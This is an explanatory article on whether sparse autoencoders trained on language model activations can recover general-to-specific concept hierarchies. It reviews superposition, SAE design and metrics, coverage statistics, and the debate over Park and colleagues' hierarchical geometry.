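# Learning semantic hierarchies from language model activations with sparse dictionaries

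## Activations, sparse dictionaries and the question

Sparse dictionary learning methods describe each item in a dataset as the sum of a few entries from a large learned list. For language models, the data are activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, and many of the learned entries match things people can name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One of their dictionaries had an entry for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and a larger one had an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge is a tourist attraction, but an ordinary dictionary is a flat list and contains no link between the two entries. The question is whether sparse dictionary learning, which uses no labels, can also recover the hierarchy from general concepts to specific ones, with "animal" above "dog" and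 "dog" above "corgi".

### What a model computes for a token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. At any depth, the running total for a token is its original vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer, and it is usually taken from the residual stream.

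In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an activation vector has 4,096 entries, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason to expect any single entry to stand for anything. If the vector has meaningful parts, they are more likely to be directions, which can combine all 4,096 entries.

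### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that an activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries. Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, a feature being something the model itself represents, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature on the present input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most recent formal version, which adds that at most $K$ of the strengths differ from zero on any one input, while the total number of features $M$ far exceeds $d$. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal for the Wimbledon title. The text involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive win, and almost nothing else out of everything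 a text could be about. (The short list already mixes levels: "tennis" is a good deal more general than "Djokovic".)

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. $M$ can therefore exceed $d$ if the model uses these directions, with some interference between features. Using them this way is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the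 time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the pentagon, the five feature directions lie 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, projecting the resulting vector onto each direction gives 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for each of the two farther ones. The last four are false readings, called interference. A nonlinear step that sets everything below a threshold to zero removes them as long as only one feature is active. When several are active, the false readings add up, and it becomes hard to tell which features are active.

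This is why sparsity matters so much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the price for the case in which a simple weighted sum of the vector's entries must recover each feature to within a fixed error. With at most $K$ features active, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as $K^2 \log M$. The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a few thousand dimensions can hold an enormous stock of them. The number active at once enters as a square, and is expensive. (If any decoding method is allowed, however elaborate, the classical theory of compressed sensing brings $K^2$ down to about $K$.)

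The hypothesis is still unproven. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to formulate it, and suggests that some directions encode a value, such as a city's coordinates, in a way that breaks the rules of adding and scaling. The word "feature" is also hard to define. In their toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last. They are wary of the second because a network may pick up on structure that nobody has a word for yet. This bears directly on hierarchy, because a feature need not correspond to a concept, in the sense of a category people can name.

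### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a real model's directions $a_i$ or strengths $z_i$ in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that estimates both from a large sample of activation vectors. It has two halves:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset, producing one score for every unit in the dictionary. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. In the basic design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the remaining scores. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$, so the decoder computes $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} +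 \sum_i h_i d_i$. Apart from the offset, this has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with $h_i$ as the estimate of a feature's strength and $d_i$ as the estimate of its direction. For the Llama model above, the encoder takes in 4,096 numbers and computes 65,536 scores, a small number of which stay above zero.

A latent is one unit of the learned dictionary, with a direction and a strength on each input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use the word in *Gemma Scope 2* to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the model supposedly has. Many papers call both "features", which causes problems when studying hierarchy, because a missing latent for "dog" does not show that the model lacks a feature for "dog".

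Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small. In the basic version,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the total strength of the active latents multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. (The directions $d_i$ must have fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every $h_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$.) The penalty encourages sparsity, but it also pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty by using a different nonlinearity, TopK, which keeps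 the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. A third option, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero when its score is below that threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets the goal that every true feature direction in the network should have a dictionary entry pointing in nearly the same direction. SAEs are not the strongest tool for this, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose them in *Towards Monosemanticity* after trying several classical dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because SAEs scale to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as a layer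 of the model, so the model can plausibly extract any feature that the encoder can.

### How researchers judge a dictionary

Dictionary size is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models range from about 16,000 to a million latents, with target L0 values between 10 and 150.

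Variance explained measures how closely the dictionary's reconstructions match the original activations. It is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation vector. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. Like their two smaller ones, it used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

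Another check is to put the rebuilt vector back into the language model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual score, loss recovered, runs from 0% if the vector is replaced with zeros to 100% if it is left unchanged. Replacing the vector with zeros damages predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on OpenAI's GPT-4, but with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

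None of these numbers measures meaning, but an automated interpretability score is meant to. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it, and a judge model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often scored about as well as SAEs trained on models with learned weights. The latents from random models mostly fired on one token or a handful of tokens, which made them easy to describe and predict. A latent that fires on the token "dog" will score well whether or not the network has learned anything about dogs, so the score is least informative for the broad, abstract latents that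 would sit at the top of a hierarchy.

The basic difficulty, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), is that a language model's true features are unknown, so every measure is a proxy. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE architecture, three times each from different random starting points, and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

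Reconstruction and sparsity are also poor guides on their own. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each possible vector its own entry. That dictionary would be ideal by the standard trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but it would contain no general latents.

### What "unsupervised" covers

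Training an SAE is unsupervised in the sense that it uses no concept labels, such as a tag marking a token as referring to a dog. The training data are activation vectors, and the loss is the one above.

Researchers often use labels after a dictionary has been trained. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled data sets, for properties such as the sentiment or language of a text, and searched each dictionary for the single latent that best predicted each label. Scores on GPT-4 improved over the course of dictionary training, which didn't use the labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of SAE tests, includes a similar search for the few latents most relevant to a given concept. Such searches are a legitimate way to find out what a dictionary contains. But a researcher who finds the "dog" latent by searching tens of thousands of candidates with a labelled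 list of dog sentences has used supervision to identify it, even though the dictionary was trained without any. This distinction matters more for hierarchies, because using labels to pick out latents for dogs and corgis, and then observing that they fire together, shows less than a procedure that finds the pair without labels.

An unsupervised method can still rely on assumptions. For example, a designer can build an SAE in which every general latent has a fixed number of specific latents beneath it. Training uses no labels, but the designer has already set the two-level structure.

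### The claim and its parts

In June 2025, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues introduced the H-SAE, an SAE of roughly this kind, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They trained it on a billion residual stream vectors from Google's Gemma 2-2B and reported that "semantic hierarchy can be learned". They also reported that building in the hierarchy made the dictionary better at reconstruction and easier to interpret.

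The phrase they used bundles together four claims, which can be true or false more or less separately:

1. The activations carry hierarchy. The model's features for general and specific concepts stand in some systematic relation to each other.
2. The dictionary holds both parents and children, the parent being the more general member of a linked pair and the child the more specific one.
3. A procedure can find the links between parents and children without labels.
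4. The resulting hierarchy matches something real.

The linear representation hypothesis does not guarantee that activations encode hierarchy. It describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, and nothing in that sum marks "corgi" as a kind of "dog". A model could in principle have a direction for every breed and none for dogs in general, and the hypothesis would still hold.

Even if the model has both a parent feature and its child, an SAE may not learn both, because training for sparsity favors covering each case with fewer active latents. Researchers have documented feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows, and feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a specific one covers instead. Peng and colleagues nonetheless predict that a large enough dictionary, trained at a suitable sparsity, will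 contain both parents and children.

Finding the links between latents is a further step, because the order of latents in a standard SAE is arbitrary and shuffling them does not change the loss. Evidence for a link has to come from elsewhere, such as which latents fire together, how their directions relate, or an architecture that ties them together from the start. Firing together is weak evidence on its own. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might well fire mostly where a latent for San Francisco does, even though a bridge is not a kind of city.

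Matching something real is the hardest of the four, partly because "real" has two meanings. The match could be with a hierarchy that people have drawn up, such as the zoological one, or with the features the model actually uses, assuming it has any. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features across different models as a sign that they are more than an artefact of one network. The two kinds of match can conflict. If a model grouped animals by the kinds of story they appear in, a dictionary that recovered its hierarchy faithfully would put the wolf nearer to the grandmother than to the corgi, and would do badly on any test based on zoology.

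## What counts as a semantic hierarchy

Every link in a zoological hierarchy is an "is-a" relation: every corgi is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal. Some hierarchies learned from language models mix is-a links with other kinds, such as a latent for divorce beneath a latent for marriage. Whether such a link counts as hierarchical depends on the definition, which varies between papers.

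### The is-a relation and its neighbours

In the strict sense, "C is-a P" means that everything that is a C is also a P. Burgun and Bodenreider (2001), in *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain*, describe is-a as a partial order. This means that every category is-a itself, that two different categories can't each be a kind of the other, and that links chain together, so if a corgi is a dog and a dog is a mammal, a corgi is a mammal. Categories therefore inherit facts from the categories above them. Anything true of all dogs is true of all corgis, so it only has to be recorded once.

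Arguments about what these links mean are much older than sparse autoencoders. Early AI researchers stored knowledge in semantic networks, which Sowa, in *Semantic Networks*, defines as graphs of interconnected nodes and arcs. Many of the arcs carried the label "is-a", and different systems meant different things by it. Brachman (1983), in *What IS-A Is and Isn't*, catalogued the common readings. Burgun and Bodenreider list six that can hold between two general concepts (the illustrations here are new):

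- Subset and superset: the set of corgis lies inside the set of dogs.
- Generalization and specialization: if something is a corgi, then it is a dog.
- Kind-of: a corgi is a recognised kind of dog. "Dogs born on a Tuesday" is a subset of dogs but not a kind of dog.
- Conceptual containment: being a polygon is part of what "triangle" means.
- Role value restriction: whatever fills a certain role must belong to a certain category, as the driver of a bus must be a person.
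- Set and prototype: the link joins the set of all elephants to the typical elephant.

*What IS-A Is and Isn't* recommends breaking is-a into components like these and building knowledge systems from them. Researchers working on sparse dictionaries have mostly not done this.

The subset reading is the easiest to test on a dictionary, because every latent defines the set of inputs on which it is active. But these inputs are pieces of text rather than objects such as dogs, so every input that activates a Golden Gate Bridge latent could also activate a San Francisco latent, even though the bridge is not a kind of city.

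Several other relations can produce the same sort of inclusion. People easily confuse is-a with instance-of, member-of and part-of, according to Ontogenesis (2010), a blog about ontologies (formal catalogues of the categories in a field). A paw is part of a dog, but it isn't a dog. Instance-of links an individual to a category, and it doesn't chain the way is-a does. For example, Lassie is a collie and collie is a breed, but Lassie is not a breed.

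Words can also be related in looser ways. "Leash" and "dog" share a topic, while "dog" and "dogma" share letters. Two things can also appear together in the data without any connection in meaning.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, deliberately use a broader relation than is-a. In their definition, the parent stands for a more general property of the input, and the child stands for a more specific property within the parent's scope, whose presence typically implies the parent's. "Tennis" under "sport" qualifies, and so does "tennis racket" under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. This definition is sensible for navigating a dictionary of thousands of latents, but it does not guarantee that a child inherits its parent's properties. For example, a racket does not have rules or a scoring system as tennis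 does.

### Trees and graphs

In a tree, each concept has at most one parent. A directed acyclic graph allows several parents and rules out only loops, which would make a concept its own ancestor.

Burgun and Bodenreider use bacteria to show why it matters whether a hierarchy is a tree or a graph. One traditional classification groups bacteria by their shape (spheres or rods) and by whether they take up a dye called the Gram stain, which gives four groups. *Salmonella* is a Gram-negative rod, so it belongs under both "Gram-negative bacteria" and "rod-shaped bacteria". A graph can show both links, but a tree has to divide by one property first and then repeat the other on each branch.

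Published methods differ on whether a concept can have more than one parent. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows each child at most one parent, and leaves the 20% of candidate children with the weakest matches without any. Grandien and colleagues allow several parents but remove redundant links, so if "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" leads to "corgi", they drop any direct link from "animal" to "corgi". In one standard SAE trained on image data, their procedure connected about 2,120 latents with about 3,011 links. A tree always has fewer links than nodes, so some of those latents must have more than one parent. A method that builds trees would have had to discard the extra links, so a missing link in a learned tree is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

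Some hierarchies also require siblings to exclude one another. This works for pedigree dog breeds, but Burgun and Bodenreider argue that it is too strict for medicine, and it looks too strict for language as well. The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues keeps only one specific latent active under each active general latent. One of its general latents, for airports, has specific latents for "US airport" and for airport size. A sentence about a very large airport in Texas should activate both, but the architecture permits only one.

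### The relation and its trace

An is-a relation is a fact about categories, independent of any language model. In a dictionary, it appears as an activation pattern in which the parent latent is active whenever the child latent is. Peng and colleagues define hierarchy in their theory by this pattern alone.

Two concepts can be hierarchically related even when their latents do not activate together. Corgis are dogs, but feature absorption can keep a "dog" latent from activating on the word "corgi". Luo and colleagues warn that in their trees, an input that activates a child does not always activate its parent.

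The trace can also exist without a semantic relation. Grandien and colleagues show an image latent that responds mainly to birds flying against an open sky. An automatic naming procedure labelled it "asheville". Its children include latents for plants and for pictures of the moon. Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to spurious co-occurrence.

A hierarchy can be real without being semantic. One of the hierarchies Peng and colleagues use to test their dictionaries consists of letter prefixes. Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so even the strict is-a relation holds. But these categories are about spelling, so they can't be used to judge whether a model organises meanings from general to specific.

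The standard measure of the trace is activation coverage, the share of inputs activating the child on which the parent is active too:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}) = \frac{N(p \text{ and } c)}{N(c)}$$

Here $N(c)$ is the number of inputs that activate the child, and $N(p \text{ and } c)$ is the number that activate both latents. Luo and colleagues call this ratio the parent-given-child probability, and Grandien and colleagues call it the activation implication score. It averaged 0.77 for the trees that Luo and colleagues learned from the 13th layer of Gemma 2-2B, so a child fired without its parent about 23% of the time on average.

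Coverage can order concepts because it is asymmetric. If the "dog" latent is active on nearly every input where the "corgi" latent is active, but "corgi" is active on few "dog" inputs, "dog" is probably the more general latent. If coverage is high in both directions, the two latents are near-duplicates.

High coverage on its own proves little. Suppose a "corgi" latent is active on 20 tokens out of 10,000, in a collection of text with a lot of news about the late Queen Elizabeth, who kept corgis. Three other latents are candidates for its parent:

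| Candidate parent | Tokens active | Active with "corgi" | Coverage of "corgi" | Coverage ÷ overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 200 | 19 | 95% | 47.5 |
| "British royal family" | 150 | 18 | 90% | 60 |
| a latent active almost everywhere | 9,800 | 20 | 100% | 1.02 |

The latent with the best coverage has nothing to do with corgis. It is active on 98% of all tokens, so by chance alone it would be active on an average of 19.6 of the 20 corgi tokens, and on all 20 about two times in three. It would cover almost every other latent in the dictionary just as well, so a procedure that relied on coverage alone would put it at the top of the whole hierarchy.

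Dividing coverage by the candidate parent's overall firing rate reveals the problem, because a ratio near 1 means the parent fires about as often when the child is active as it does overall. Grandien and colleagues link a child to a parent when coverage, weighted towards inputs where the child is strongly active, reaches 0.9. To deal with the problem, they then remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, or a little over 300 of its 6,144 latents. They also ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 images, since coverage calculated from so few is mostly noise.

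Neither correction removes the royal family, whose ratio in this made-up collection is better than that of "dog". These statistics can show that two latents occur together and which one is broader, but not why they occur together.

Coverage below 100% also breaks the chaining that makes is-a useful. Burgun and Bodenreider give an example from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The system records Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, as an autoimmune disease. This link really means "is generally a", because tuberculosis can also cause Addison's disease. Chaining the links therefore gives the false conclusion that tuberculous Addison's disease is autoimmune.

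A 90% threshold admits this kind of link. For example, a latent for Addison's disease might fire on 1,000 inputs, with a latent for autoimmune disease active on 900 of them. A latent for tuberculous Addison's disease might fire on 50 inputs, all among the other 100. "Addison's disease" then covers "tuberculous Addison's disease" completely, and "autoimmune disease" covers "Addison's disease" at 90%, so both links pass. But "autoimmune disease" covers "tuberculous Addison's disease" at 0%. Readers of a learned hierarchy several levels deep should therefore check the coverage between distant levels directly.

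### What the published examples show

The table below sorts thirteen parent-child links from three papers by relation. The links under marriage, Bay Area and airports come from the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues. The science links come from the trees that Luo and colleagues learned together with their dictionaries. Peng and colleagues extracted the food and music links from correlations between latents in a large standard SAE.

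| Parent → child | Relation | Is-a? |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage → divorce | Topical: a divorce ends a marriage | No |
| Marriage → engagement | Topical: an engagement comes before a marriage | No |
| Bay Area → Stanford | Part-whole: Stanford lies within the region | No |
| Airports → "US airport" | A US airport is an airport | Yes |
| Airports → the token "airport" | Shared spelling: the child follows one word | No |
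| Airports → airport size | Attribute: size is a property of an airport | No |
| Science, technology and research → scientific disciplines | Topical: research takes place within disciplines | No |
| Scientific disciplines → words such as "science" and "scientists" | Shared spelling | No |
| Scientific disciplines → names such as "biology" and "physics" | Instance-of: biology is one of the disciplines | No |
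| Food → potatoes | Potatoes are food | Yes |
| Potatoes → hash browns | Ingredient: people make hash browns from potatoes | No |
| Music → jazz | Jazz is a kind of music | Yes |
| Jazz → John Coltrane | Topical: Coltrane was a jazz musician | No |

Only three of the thirteen examples are is-a links. The researchers picked the examples for display, so this count can't be used to estimate how common is-a links are in these dictionaries. Some of the classifications are also debatable. If the "potatoes" latent actually responds to potato dishes, then its link to hash browns is strictly an is-a link.

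Nearly all thirteen examples would satisfy the broader definition of Grandien and colleagues, because the parent usually applies to a text about the child. The examples are therefore decent evidence that dictionaries can arrange topics from broad to narrow, but much weaker evidence for a taxonomy like the zoological one, in which "corgi" sits beneath "dog" because corgis are dogs.

The size of the input also matters. Muchane and colleagues and Luo and colleagues trained on an activation vector for each token, while Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. A text about Coltrane is very likely to be about jazz, so the latents for Coltrane and jazz can be expected to activate together when the input is a whole text.

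All of these classifications rest on short labels, and Luo and colleagues caution that their labels oversimplify what the latents respond to. Another example comes from Muchane and colleagues, who also trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. It learned a latent for US states with a latent for Midwestern states beneath it. The labels fit an is-a link, but the token used to illustrate it is "Chicago", a city in a Midwestern state, so the latents seem to respond to places connected with the states as well as to the states themselves.

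The "engagement" latent in the table has a similar problem. One of the texts that activate it most strongly is about a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle. Muchane and colleagues also give one of its siblings the same name as the parent, "marriage". The is-a relation holds trivially between those two latents, so the link adds nothing to the hierarchy.

### Three hard cases from image models

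Grandien and colleagues worked with image models, where one can see what has gone wrong with a latent by looking at the pictures that activate it. The following cases come from an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text.

The first is a latent for birds, with various types of bird beneath it and also angels. Grandien and colleagues suggest that wings and feathers are the likely reason. Angels aren't birds, but the parent latent may represent winged, feathered things, in which case the angels are in the right place and the label "birds" is wrong. One could test this by checking whether the latent also fires on feathered costumes but not on a plucked chicken. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the model has misclassified angels or a person has misnamed the latent.

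The same hierarchy has chickens beneath birds, and roosters, hens and eggs beneath chickens. In a picture of an egg, the evidence for an egg can be stronger than the evidence that a chicken laid it, so the egg latent may be more active than its parent, the chicken latent. If activation strength measures evidence, a general concept should be at least as active as any of its special cases, because nothing can be more likely to be a hen than to be a chicken. An egg suggests a chicken but is not a kind of chicken, so this rule does not apply to it. Grandien and colleagues accept such cases as reasonable, and expect the parent to be stronger only on average over many images. Their example of a racket that might be for tennis or squash works the same way.

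The general latent "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it, and billiards has two subcategories of its own. Swimming pools and ponds are both bodies of water, so they could share a parent in the strict sense, but a billiard table looks like neither. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on language, which places visually different things close together because they share the word "pool".

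Peng and colleagues found a similar latent in a text dictionary of 4,096 latents. It fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. Their dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. They treat the original latent as a mixture that a larger dictionary can separate, rather than a general concept with three special cases. Coverage can't be used to distinguish the two, because a "pool" latent that fires on every picture of billiards covers billiards perfectly in either case. To count as a semantic parent, the "pool" latent would have to represent something that swimming pools and billiard tables have in common besides their name.

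## Whether language models represent hierarchy at all

Researchers can test the first of the four claims, that activations carry hierarchy, without a sparse dictionary. They take a human-made hierarchy, use its labels to compute a vector for each concept, and check whether the vectors are related as the hierarchy predicts. Because these methods use labels, their success does not show that an unsupervised dictionary would find the same vectors. But if these methods failed, there would probably be no hierarchy for a dictionary to find.

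### A parent plus a refinement

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed an exact geometry for hierarchy. It applies to the model's last step, which scores each possible next token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding with the final activation vector, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding a vector to the activation therefore changes each token's logit by the dot product of that vector with the token's unembedding.

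In Park and colleagues' definition, a vector represents "dog" if adding it makes dog words more likely without changing the odds of "corgi" against "poodle", or of English against French. A vector that raised the odds of "corgi" against "poodle" would be a blend of "dog" and "corgi". Every dog word must therefore have the same dot product with the dog vector. They choose the origin so that this product is zero for all other words, and the vector's length so that the product for dog words equals the length squared.

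They prove that if such vectors exist, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it:

$$\ell_{\text{corgi}} = \ell_{\text{dog}} + r_{\text{corgi}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{dog}} \cdot r_{\text{corgi}} = 0$$

Here is a made-up example in three dimensions. Let $\ell_{\text{dog}} = (2, 0, 0)$, $\ell_{\text{corgi}} = (2, 2, 0)$ and $\ell_{\text{poodle}} = (2, 0, 2)$. The corgi refinement is then $(0, 2, 0)$. The following token vectors satisfy all the conditions:

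| Token | Token vector | Product with $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ | Product with $\ell_{\text{corgi}}$ | Product with $r_{\text{corgi}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "corgi" | (2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| "poodle" | (2, −2, 2) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| "dog" | (2, −2, −2) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| "cat" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the dog vector raises the logits of all three dog words by 4 relative to the logit of "cat", which multiplies their odds against "cat" by about 55. The odds of "corgi" against "poodle" stay the same. Adding the corgi refinement raises the odds of "corgi" against the other dog words and does not change the logit of "cat".

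Siblings form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. With two breeds, the shape is a line segment from $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 2)$. A third breed would make it a triangle, and a fourth a tetrahedron. Every point of the shape has the same first coordinate, so the shape is at right angles to the dog vector. The pattern repeats at each level, so the step from "mammal" to "dog" is at right angles to the step from "dog" to "corgi".

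Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how one measures. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings, which means subtracting the average and rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding of token $y$. The model's probabilities stay the same as long as the activations undergo the inverse rescaling. Without whitening, the right angles disappear. The procedure also works only at the final layer, because it relies on the unembeddings. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers open, but Muchane and colleagues nonetheless based their H-SAE on the final-layer geometry.

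### The WordNet tests

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the is-a relation. They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Gemma-2B's unembeddings have 2,048 dimensions. A smaller set of tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where non-members should score 0 and members 1, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the unembeddings represent many WordNet categories, since random lists of words don't share a direction that extends to new members.

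They also tested adding a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal". On average, animal words gained 5.1 in log-odds against plant words, while reptile words lost only 0.06 against mammal words. Some reptile-mammal pairs shifted more than that average, since the standard deviation across pairs was 1.2. These numbers follow from the unembeddings alone and are the same for every context, so they provide little evidence about how the model computes anything in its earlier layers.

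Finally, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the child's refinement. The values for the noun hierarchy were close to 0, which means the vectors were nearly at right angles, as predicted. Researchers soon disagreed about whether this is evidence of anything.

### Nonsense with the same geometry

In late 2024, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on categories that should not form a hierarchy (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*). They tried a set of emotions and a set of five nonsense categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects. The plots looked much like the ones for animals, even when random numbers replaced the trained unembeddings.

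One reason is that two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Whitening also tends to make vectors perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular to each other, and any hierarchy, even an invented one, would then satisfy the theorem.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, and a made-up category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c and has a subcategory, "lant", that contains only a. Suppose the six token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vector for "blegg" is the average of a, b and c, and the vector for "lant" is a. The dot products of "blegg" with "lant" and with itself are both 1/3, so the difference "lant" − "blegg" is exactly at right angles to "blegg". (The post uses the sum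 of a, b and c, which gives −2 instead of 0, but Park and colleagues' rule for length requires the average.) Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles, and for real models the argument holds only approximately.

The polytopes are even weaker evidence. Any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and in so many dimensions a random point almost never lands inside a shape with a modest number of corners. A commenter on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and got similar shapes, though their corners were nearer to the centre than those of the animal categories. So the existence of a polytope is uninformative, though its size may carry some information.

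One of the paper's authors replied in the same comments that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimate of the joy vector. With one, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. The author also agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described several new ones.

The first baseline replaces each child's real parent with a random concept, and the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is then far from 0. This is expected, because subtracting an unrelated vector from the child leaves the negative of that vector in the difference. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. It is 0 only if the child's projection onto its parent equals the parent, which high dimensionality does not guarantee.

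The second baseline keeps the word lists but shuffles the unembeddings among the words. The right angles remain, as they do for "blegg" and "lant", because a child's words are a subset of its parent's. So with complete word lists, the prediction holds whether or not the words mean anything.

Park and colleagues broke this dependence by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine moved to about −0.2. Simple averages of random vectors behave similarly, giving about −0.24 for a child with half as many words as its parent. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed close to 0. This last result is the most important, because it suggests that words in a category share a component, and that words in a child category have both the child's component and the parent's.

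In the comments, the critics called the new shuffling controls "much better" but still worried about steering, or changing a model's output by adding vectors to its activations. If "joy" and "sadness" are not opposites in the whitened space, subtracting one may not produce the other.

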